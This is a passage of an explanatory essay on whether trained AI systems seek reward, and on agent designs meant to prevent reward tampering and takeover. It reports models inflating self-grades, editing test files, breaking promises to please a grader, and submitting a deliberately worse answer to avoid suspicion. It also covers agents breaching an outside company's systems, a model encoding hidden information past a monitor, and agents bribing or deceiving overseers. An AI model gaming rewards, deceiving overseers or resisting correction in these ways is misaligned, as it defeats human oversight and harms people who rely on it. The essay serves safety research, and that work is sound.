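Cohen also has an answer about evolution, which he describes to Hear This Idea as a slow and rather stupid optimiser. It can test a tendency only by putting it into real people and waiting for their children. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to change human instincts, so few men are eager to donate, even though donating could give them many more children. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could instead train an agent on imagined cases, including ones in which the usual signs of success don't coincide with reward, and so remove tendencies that fail to maximise reward far more quickly. Only algorithms that actually train on such cases have this advantage, though Cohen expects future reinforcement learning algorithms in general to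 discard less rewarding behaviour much faster than evolution has.

Language models complicate both positions. Developers train them to predict enormous amounts of text before any training by reward, so they begin reward training with habits, concepts and something like preferences. By Cohen's own reasoning about instincts, such a system isn't a pure reinforcement learner, and it may have goals that reward did not create. But the same text teaches it what reward is. In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked this. He had assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in its training, so training would have none to strengthen. A language model can have such thoughts from the start of reward training, and if they lead to higher scores, training will strengthen them.

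### What each side has to show

Cohen needs evidence that ordinary training produces systems that keep track of where their reward comes from and pursue it even when that no longer means doing the task. For the argument about catastrophe, these systems must also care about reward far enough into the future for gaining control to be worthwhile. Turner needs evidence that highly capable systems, trained on a wide range of tasks, still choose the task when they know that doing something else would earn the reward.

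Turner has stated what would prove him wrong. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, a system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, in a variety of settings. This tendency would have to come from standard training rather than from instructions or examples that taught it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them.

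Much of the confusion about the evidence comes from treating three kinds of behaviour as one. The cleaning robot could display any of them:

| Behaviour | What the robot does | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed test | Sweeps dust under the rug | It gets presses although the floor is dirty |
| Caring about the score | Does whatever it believes will earn presses | It changes its behaviour when only its belief about the presses changes |
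| Seeking lasting control of reward | Tapes the button down and guards it | It gives up presses now, or takes risks, to secure later ones |

A robot can exploit the test out of habit, without wanting reward. Developers often call this reward hacking, which encourages people to assume that the system wants reward. A language model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" doesn't necessarily want reward either. It may mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating what it has read about AI. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

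### From flattery to tampering

In a 2024 study that is now mainly of historical interest, Williams and colleagues trained language models on user feedback, and the models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Such training strengthens whatever behaviour earned approval from each type of user, so the result doesn't require a model that wants approval. The study also shows how hard such behaviour can be to detect. If one user in fifty were susceptible, someone who tested the model on fifty randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

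Denison and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether training a model on minor misbehaviour leads to worse misbehaviour. They trained a model on a series of tasks that began with flattery and moved to steadily worse conduct, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner took this as support for his view, because the model could have changed its reward but almost never did. But training on the lesser misbehaviour did sometimes lead to tampering, which is hard to explain if each reward strengthens only a narrow habit. The result supports a weak version of each side's claim, and it comes from a model much less capable than those of 2026.

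### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control over the number that trained them. Their models answered a question and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. The theory behind the experiment is short. If one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and honest work produces at most $r_{\text{task}}$, then choosing the first action over honest work gains at least

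$$1-r_{\text{task}}$$

whatever the discount factor. An honest worker who earns 0.9 would gain at least 0.1 by awarding himself full marks. The result has no exception for short horizons, because the manipulation takes a single step, always works and carries no risk. In those respects the self-grade resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box more than a supervisor's button.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. They compared three conditions. In the first, the models gave no grade and an outside measure set their reward. In the second, the models graded themselves, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward.

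When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92 on summaries but was only about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right, so a system can exploit its reward while still doing the task.

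When the grade had no effect, the gap on summaries was already about 0.55, so the incentive accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure of accuracy, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that graded it 0.7 would not be overstating its quality.

Africa and Ting call the behaviour wireheading because the models control the measurement, but by the distinctions in the table it is exploitation. REINFORCE would make high grades more common even in a system that didn't know what a grade was for, just as it made the robot use the bin. The models also didn't have to discover a way into the reward channel, since the experimenters had made the grade one of the models' ordinary outputs. Separating the grade from the reward removed most of the inflation on the tasks with clear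 answers, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway, to influence whether people deploy it.

Other experiments put language model agents into safety gridworlds, small grid puzzles that researchers designed to expose faults in learning agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' failures, and that the failures result from giving capable models a flawed measure of the real goal. Both Turner and Cohen would predict this, because a flawed measure rewards the wrong behaviour whether the agent is trying to score well on it or has only picked up a habit.

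### Changing only what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt so far to separate caring about the score from habit. The study is by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that the model's beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards change what it does. The study also counts evaluators and monitors that a model meets after training as graders, so its definition of reward-seeking is somewhat broader than pursuing the reward used in training.

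Telling a model what the grader wants and watching its reaction doesn't work well, because capable models recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between a grader and a user to GPT-5.5, it treated the contrast as a trap and wrote the code the user would like. They therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as memos, news reports and academic papers, that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

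Changing a single belief caused another problem. In an early trial, the researchers used a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It read documents about an invented European law that required a particular coding style. It decided that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learned of a grader's taste might adopt it because it assumed that users shared the taste. To prevent this, the researchers made two copies of each model and taught them opposite things. One copy learned that the grader prefers style *f* and that users prefer the alternative. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses style *f* at a rate $p_1$ and the second uses it at a rate $p_2$, the measure is

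$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for a rate of 50% and about 2.2 for a rate of 90%. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers used odds because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't get much closer.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right loyalty every time. In one test, the version trained to please graders used a particular style 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when users preferred it and the grader didn't. On three harder sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly.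 The researchers blame weak training of that version, but they can't rule out that their documents also favour the grader a little. A constant bias of that kind would distort the result for any single model but wouldn't explain a difference between two models given the same documents.

### What changed during one training run

Those differences are the main result. Højmark and colleagues took four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They retrained each copy into 36 versions, covering three coding styles and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law, and tested the versions on 14 sets of coding tasks.

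On average, the preference for the grader over each of its three rivals (users, leadership and European law) grew from the early copies to the late ones. Preferences among those three rivals changed comparatively little. If the late copies had simply become better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have shifted too. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

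A preference about quotation marks doesn't harm anyone, and the code works either way. The promise test carries more weight. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and it can complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

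| Copy of the model | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

When the model believed that the grader rewards task completion, the early copy's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled, and the late copy's rose by a factor of almost 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late copy wrote that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concluded that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and then broke it.

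The 87% is close to how often the late copy broke the promise before it read any documents. So the documents about a ruthless grader had little effect, and almost all the change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. This suggests that the late copy already acted as if graders cared only about finished tasks, and that its honesty depended on learning otherwise. A developer might find it encouraging that the model became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but it would presumably become dishonest again if it came to believe that the grader had changed.

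These results count against a strong form of Turner's view, in which reward leaves behind habits and goals that have nothing to do with reward, but they don't meet his own test. When the documents described a ruthless grader, pleasing it meant finishing the task, so the model didn't have to choose between them. When they described an honest grader, the model usually gave up the task to satisfy it, which is nearer to what Turner asked for. But satisfying that grader meant keeping a promise, which is also ordinary good behaviour, and both kinds of document made honesty more salient to the model. The model also didn't try to alter its score in either case.

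The study is also limited to one training run of one family of models, and mostly to short tasks. Retraining on documents might change a model in ways nobody noticed. The researchers had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model didn't care about its grader or the documents had failed to convince it.

### When exploiting tests turns into caring about them

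The same method can measure what happens to a system that learns to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted. Both learned to edit the files that contained the tests. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in that training, then compared each model with its original version on short programming tasks. The figures give the average shift towards the grader's preference on one coding style, in percentage points:

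| Model | Original version | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to a grader's preferences in programming style. In this model, learning to exploit a test apparently went together with learning to pursue high scores in general.

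Kimi also learned to edit the tests, but when the grader's preference conflicted with users' preferences, the gap in the grader's favour rose only from 0 to 7 points. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had internalised its training less. If the measurement is right, a system can cheat regularly and still give little weight to its grader's preferences. The comparison is limited because all the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

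Anthropic's November 2025 study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that models which learned to cheat in training also behaved worse on prompts unrelated to the cheating. Højmark and colleagues think this happens because the models treat a grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Alternatively, a model that repeatedly does what it knows its developers don't want may come to act like a generally untrustworthy character. A model that pursues approval should behave well whenever it believes a grader rewards good behaviour, while a model with an untrustworthy character should sometimes misbehave even when this lowers its score. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by applying the method from the study of beliefs about graders to models trained like Anthropic's.

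### Signs in recent frontier systems

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from models not trained specifically to cheat. A late copy from the o3 run was asked for an odd number and given a hidden note that a grader would reward even ones, and it ignored the user's request. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late copies wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. These figures are very similar for the two copies, although the experiments with documents found a large difference between them. Counting how often a model mentions its grader may therefore miss most of what changes during training.

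Models may also keep track of graders without mentioning them. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second result is stronger evidence for assumption 1 because it suggests that the model was using its representation of the grader to earn reward.

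During testing, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A system that cared only about its immediate score would have taken the perfect one, so this model was also weighing what people might do afterwards. This is a small example of the planning that lasting control would require, although the model may have wanted only to get away with cheating on this task.

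### What a reward-seeker would respond to

If some trained systems do seek reward, what they do outside training depends on why they seek it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. Both would behave well under a competent grader. If the grader disappeared, the first would have nothing to aim at, while the second could pursue its other goal. Their experiments can't tell the two apart, because both would change their behaviour on learning that the grader had changed.

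A model may also seek reward in some settings and not in others. One trained heavily on programming tasks might think about graders whenever it sees unit tests, but rely on ordinary helpful habits in conversation. Developers who looked for reward-seeking only in conversation would miss it.

Punishing misbehaviour may not remove the tendency. Suppose the late copy of o3 breaks a promise, receives a low score and stops. It may have come to value honesty, or it may have learned only that this kind of grader checks for broken promises. The two lessons lead to the same behaviour in every situation the developers grade. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

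A reward-seeker might also respond to offers from anyone other than its developers. Cohen raised this in his interview when one of his hosts asked about a world with several comparably capable agents. He first considered using moderately advanced agents to guard a more advanced one. He imagined the stronger agent offering to take over the world and give all the guards maximal reward forever if they raised no alarm, and he saw no reason for them to refuse. The offer works only if the guards care about reward that would come much later and from a new source, and believe the stronger agent's promise. A guard that cared only about its score on the present task would have no reason to accept, and might report the offer if reporting earned points.

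### The missing evidence about lasting control

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People cite this incident more often than any other as an example of large-scale reward-seeking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked. This fits an agent that cares about its score and forms hypotheses about where the score comes from, as assumption 1 requires. It also shows that agents with such an interest can do real damage to outsiders without any plan to take over. But an agent could want to know how its scorer works simply to pass the test, without wanting to control the scorer.

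None of these experiments gave a system the chance to sacrifice something to secure its reward beyond the current task. Denison and colleagues let a model alter its reward, but altering it once doesn't show whether the model would defend it. Africa and Ting's models could set each grade but had nothing to gain by securing the next one. Most of Højmark and colleagues' tasks were too short for a long-term plan.

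A direct test could check whether a model switches from pleasing people to seizing control when seizing control would earn more reward. Suppose a model earns 0.9 on each task by honest work. It can instead score nothing on three tasks while it takes permanent control of the scoring program, which will then award it 1 on every later task. With ten tasks left, honest work yields 9 and taking control yields 7, but with a hundred left, the totals are 90 and 97. The two plans are equal at 30 tasks. A model that exploits weak tests from habit has no reason to change its choice at that point, and neither does one that cares only about its current score. A model that began to take control of the scoring program when more than about 30 tasks remained would be behaving as the argument for harm predicts.

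## Agent designs that give up one of the assumptions

A model designed never to plan more than ten tasks ahead would have no reason to take control of the scoring program in the last example. The argument for harm needs all six of Cohen's assumptions and some he didn't list, such as a long horizon, so a design that reliably violates one of them should prevent this kind of catastrophe. Researchers have developed several such designs, mostly in theory. All of them have drawbacks. They usually make the agent less capable, and some expose people to a different harm.

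### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes a boxed myopic agent, which maximizes only the reward within the current episode. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 for each remaining step. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are already fixed.

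Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns 0.9 on each. After 60 steps, it finds a way to persuade the operator to leave and start a program that would take over the world. His leaving would end the episode, so the agent would lose the remaining 40 steps, or 36 units of reward, and gain nothing from the takeover even if it were certain to succeed. This removes assumption 5, that the agent can probably manage anything that no theoretical argument rules out, because the room provides the basis for such an argument. Without the room, the agent might seize its reward within an episode, and without the short horizon, it could use the operator to prepare for later episodes.

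The agent leaves experimenting to a second person, the mentor, who chooses all its actions in some episodes. The mentor takes over more often when the agent expects to learn more from those episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect the agent to do far better than the mentor, because people miss much of what they could learn from their observations, but they haven't proved this.

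Power outside the room is useless to this agent, but the agent must also believe this. It might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this version of the proximal hypothesis fits the history perfectly. The design therefore uses a prior that limits memory use within episodes. A hypothesis may use unlimited memory to compute what happens between episodes, but it loses weight for each memory cell it needs to compute an episode's rewards from that episode's actions. A hypothesis in which the outside world does not change while the door is shut needs few cells. One in which the rewards depend on later tampering should need more, because it must also compute events outside the room.

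With a severe enough penalty on memory use, the agent will almost certainly reach a point after which it always plans as if outside events can't affect its reward. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth. The only evidence for this is indirect. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also doesn't establish when the agent will reach that point. For the period before it, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* offers only an informal argument that the agent will learn that an open door ends its reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans involving it.

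### What the operator carries out of the room

The room doesn't protect the operator from the agent. Suppose the operator needs emergency treatment, and he describes his symptoms and asks the agent whether he should get it. An honest answer would make him leave the room, and the agent would lose the rest of its reward, so it tells him that he is fine.

More generally, the agent gains by convincing the operator, and being right helps only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter accept this, but answer that a deceived operator is not a catastrophe, so people can adjust the arrangement until it works. A team could try the agent's proposal, learn what was wrong with it, and then be better informed when they ask for the strongest argument against the next one. That seems reasonable for proposals that fail visibly and soon. It is less reassuring for philosophical or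 political arguments, where the agent's objection may be as misleading as its original answer.

Critics worry that the agent might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that makes him generous with reward, and that he might then spread it. A defender can reply that the agent has no reason to favour ideas that do damage in the outside world, so any disaster would be an accident. But the risk of an accident grows with repeated attempts. If one in twenty ways of winning over an operator were disastrous, the first attempt would carry a 5% risk, and a team that blocked each trick it discovered and then tried again would face a 64% risk over twenty attempts.

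The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. It could carry out the threat only through him, whether or not he knew it, so he could prevent the damage by leaving and doing nothing. He would have to give up whatever he had come to ask for.

### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, leave the agent its long horizon and change how it handles uncertainty. Their pessimistic agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its beliefs. It then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these hypotheses gives it, and follows the plan whose worst case is best:

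$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is a plan, ν is one of the hypotheses in the set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, and *V* is the expected reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot assigns 95% probability to the proximal hypothesis and 5% to the distal one. Mopping gives a reward of 0.9 per step under both. If the robot holds the button down itself, it gets 1 under the proximal hypothesis and 0 under the distal one, an average of 0.95, so a robot that maximized average reward would hold the button down. With β at 99%, the robot keeps both hypotheses. The worst case for holding the button down is then 0, so it continues mopping. With β at 90%, the proximal hypothesis alone reaches the threshold, so the robot considers only that one and holds the button down.

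The design removes assumption 2 because the agent can refuse to run a test even when it knows the test would benefit it on average. Cohen and Hutter present the argument about reward intervention only informally, and they think readers should demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones. Caution is warranted here because a supervisor's mistakes can refute the distal hypothesis, and the robot would then drop it from the set.

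The theorem about the pessimistic agent gives more durable protection. For any event that has never happened, there is a hypothesis on which the world behaves normally until the event and then gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior contains a similar hypothesis, but someone has to specify the obedient policy. The pessimistic agent's own hypotheses include one of this kind for every event below a certain level of complexity, and nothing observed before the event can count against it. If the set the agent uses to find worst cases includes this hypothesis, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, lets a mentor choose.

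The probability that the agent is never the first to cause an event *E* is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $c_E$ is the weight of the threatening version relative to it. If the threat takes 20 extra bits to write down and the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1%, a 99% guarantee requires a set that covers all but about one ten-billionth of the agent's beliefs. A long period in which the mentor chooses every action would raise $w(\mu)$ and make the requirement easier to meet.

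Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and consults the mentor less and less. It can also outperform the mentor. In their example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which brings a reward of 1, and tails, which brings 0.5. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

The main objection is that nobody can run the agent except with very simple sets of hypotheses. Another is that the agent avoids new things whether they are good or bad. If the first cure for a disease is as easy to describe as the first takeover, a set of hypotheses large enough to prevent the takeover will also prevent the cure, unless the mentor steps in. The guarantee also lapses once a precedent exists, so if the mentor has ever leaned a mop on the button, the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid doing the same.

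### Staying close to what a person would do

A designer can also limit how far the agent departs from human behaviour. In one version, which Jessica Taylor introduced as quantilisation, the agent picks at random from the best few per cent of the plans a person might produce. If a person would attempt a takeover in one plan in a million, an agent that picks from the best 1% does so at most once in ten thousand choices. Even if the agent knows exactly how much reward the takeover would bring, it can't fully act on that knowledge, so this design also removes part of assumption 2.

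Developers of language models commonly use a related limit when they train by reward. They measure how far the trained policy π has moved from a base policy ρ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible actions *a*. The divergence is infinite if a policy ever takes an action that the base policy would never take. It is about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the policy always takes an action that the base policy would take once in 22,000 times. With a person as the base policy, this would strongly protect against anything the person would never do.

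Developers have only a model that predicts the person's policy, though, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters. Suppose a supervisor would never set fire to the curtains, but a model of her gives a one-in-a-million chance that she would. A robot that follows the model exactly, and so sets fire to them once in a million times, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from her. Training makes the model give high probability to what she does, but doesn't force it to give zero probability to what she never does.

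A careful Bayesian predictor makes the problem worse in new situations. It must give some weight to the hypothesis that people behave as they always have until some new event *E*, and then do whatever brings the most reward, because nothing in its data contradicts this. If the part about *E* takes 100 bits to write down, the hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-100}$ of the weight of the one it modifies. An agent can wait for *E* and then follow this hypothesis for the rest of its life at a total divergence from the predictor of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. This total doesn't depend on how long the agent lives or how safely the people in the data behaved.

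More data hardly helps. Once a simple event has occurred, it can no longer serve as *E*, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, the unmodified model played the student, and the agent received reward when a separate program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The researchers capped the agent's divergence from the unmodified model at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowed divergence at the start to say nothing. The student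 gave empty replies, and continued silence then added very little divergence. The agent also switched to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent had diverged further from real people than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the unmodified model's to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. Allowing the same total divergence over a longer conversation didn't make silence less frequent, so a small divergence per word offers little reassurance.

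The experiment produced silence, which is very different from a takeover. It supports the claim that a predictor is slow to rule out simple behaviour and that an agent can easily amplify it. The theorem also requires that the plans that bring nearly maximal reward in the real world be simple, and the experiment doesn't test this.

The proposed repair is to make the imitation pessimistic. The predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the person gives it. If one of these hypotheses is correct, the predictor never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, and an agent within a given divergence of the predictor is also within that divergence of the person. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. It asks less and less over time, but somebody has to be available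 to help. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to build a practical version, and they concede that any such limit could hold back an agent that might have surpassed people.

### Changing what the agent maximises

The designs described so far still maximise reward, within limits. Other designs give the agent a different goal, so they drop the condition in assumption 1 that the agent aims at the reward it receives.

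By 2012, Bill Hibbard had come to prefer model-based utility functions, which score a plan by the state of the world in the agent's own model. A plan to put a photograph of a clean floor over the robot's camera scores badly, because the robot's model would then contain a dirty floor and a photograph. Likewise, Ring and Orseau's delusion box would change the robot's inputs but not the things it values.

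*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes current-reward-function optimisation as one of its remedies. The agent keeps an ordinary reward function but uses the current version to judge every possible future. If a cleaning robot built this way considers rewriting its function so that it always returns 1, it scores the result with the function it has now, which gives no reward for a dirty floor.

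Cohen objects that this remedy needs a known environment. Someone who doesn't know in advance how the agent will represent floors can only write a reward function that takes the camera image as its input. The table shows how much that matters, for a robot that stops cleaning once it has interfered:

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Model-based utility | Current function, reads the floor itself | Current function, reads the camera image |
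|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Put a photograph of a clean floor over the lens | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewrite the reward function to return 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a grid of tiles, the designer can write a function that depends directly on the state of the floor, because she made the floor. In a house, the last column is the realistic case, and there the robot uses the photograph. Model-based utility has a similar difficulty, because someone has to identify which parts of a model that the machine built represent the floor or the people.

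Judging the future by its current function can also make the agent resist correction. If its developers plan to improve the function, the agent predicts that its later self will pursue something else, which is a loss by the current function. A variant that plans as if its function will never change has no such reason to resist, but it also makes no effort to protect the function from accidents.

Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter proposed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. An agent that can choose its evidence might still tape down the button to convince itself that dirty floors have high utility, so Everitt and Hutter restrict its actions. Roughly, the agent may act only if the reward it predicts from its knowledge of the world matches the reward it would expect from an honest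 report. The robot predicts a reward of 1 if it tapes down the button, but expects an honest supervisor to give about 0.1 for a dirty floor, so the rule forbids taping. Within their model, this removes the incentive to wirehead without requiring a list of forbidden actions.

The rule works only if the designers choose the possible utility functions well. If one of them values only the button being down, every past reward is evidence for it, and a robot convinced of it would treat the reward from a taped button as accurate. The designers have to leave that function out or give it very little weight, which makes assumption 3 false by construction. As with Everitt and colleagues' limit on corrupt states, the protection comes from the agent's initial beliefs.

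### Approving a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a design on trained language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA strengthens it only according to the reward for that step, $r^I$, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, $r^A$:

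$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right)$$

The overseer considers an action's later effects so that the agent doesn't have to, and gives the estimate without seeing the outcome. This removes the long horizon and also makes assumption 4 fail, because no later reward can make up for a test that lowers the agent's reward now. If a takeover needs a hundred preparatory steps, training gives the agent no reason to take any step that looks useless or alarming to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step.

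The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, using the same rewards for both:

- A model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The graders checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced easy tests and code that scored well on them but badly on hidden ones. MONA scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the hidden ones.
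- A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever objected. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
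- An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the block go in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The loan experiment is the most striking, since nobody had taught the model a code. It is also artificial, because the researchers built the data so that cheating would be rewarded. They also had to tell the programming model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve. Both language tasks had only two steps, far fewer than a takeover would need.

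The result depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. In one variation of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the work and used its score as the approval. The agent learned to cheat again by passing the nationality to the frozen copy without the monitor noticing. Approval has to rest on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, which also limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which an overseer would probably have rated poorly because it looked like a blunder to expert Go players.

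Michael Cohen's objection that people's forecasts can't make an agent more capable than an imitator applies here too. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that people can often recognise a good step they wouldn't have thought of. If they are right, the agent can surpass its overseer by proposing better steps, but only steps whose value the overseer can see.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that looks up the expected answers, and any agent trained this way gains reward by misleading the overseer about the current step. A model might also have goals, acquired in earlier training, that MONA never rewarded. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because they thought systems at the time could do only limited damage and ordinary monitoring would catch most of it.

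### What each design gives up

| Design | Assumption removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed myopic agent | 5, and the long horizon | It handles only tasks that someone can judge inside the room, and it can still manipulate that person |
| Pessimistic agent | 2 | Nobody can compute it for a realistic world, and it avoids beneficial novelty too |
| Quantilisation or a KL limit | Part of 2 | It limits superhuman ability, and it can fail if the policy it stays close to is only a prediction of a person |
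| Model-based utility function | The aim at received reward in 1 | Somebody has to locate what people value inside a learned model |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The aim at received reward in 1 | It needs a known environment, and the agent may resist correction |
| Value reinforcement learning | The aim at received reward in 1, and 3 | The designers have to exclude the wrong utility functions in advance |
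| MONA | 4, and the long horizon | The agent learns only plans that make sense to its overseer, and it can still cheat within a step |
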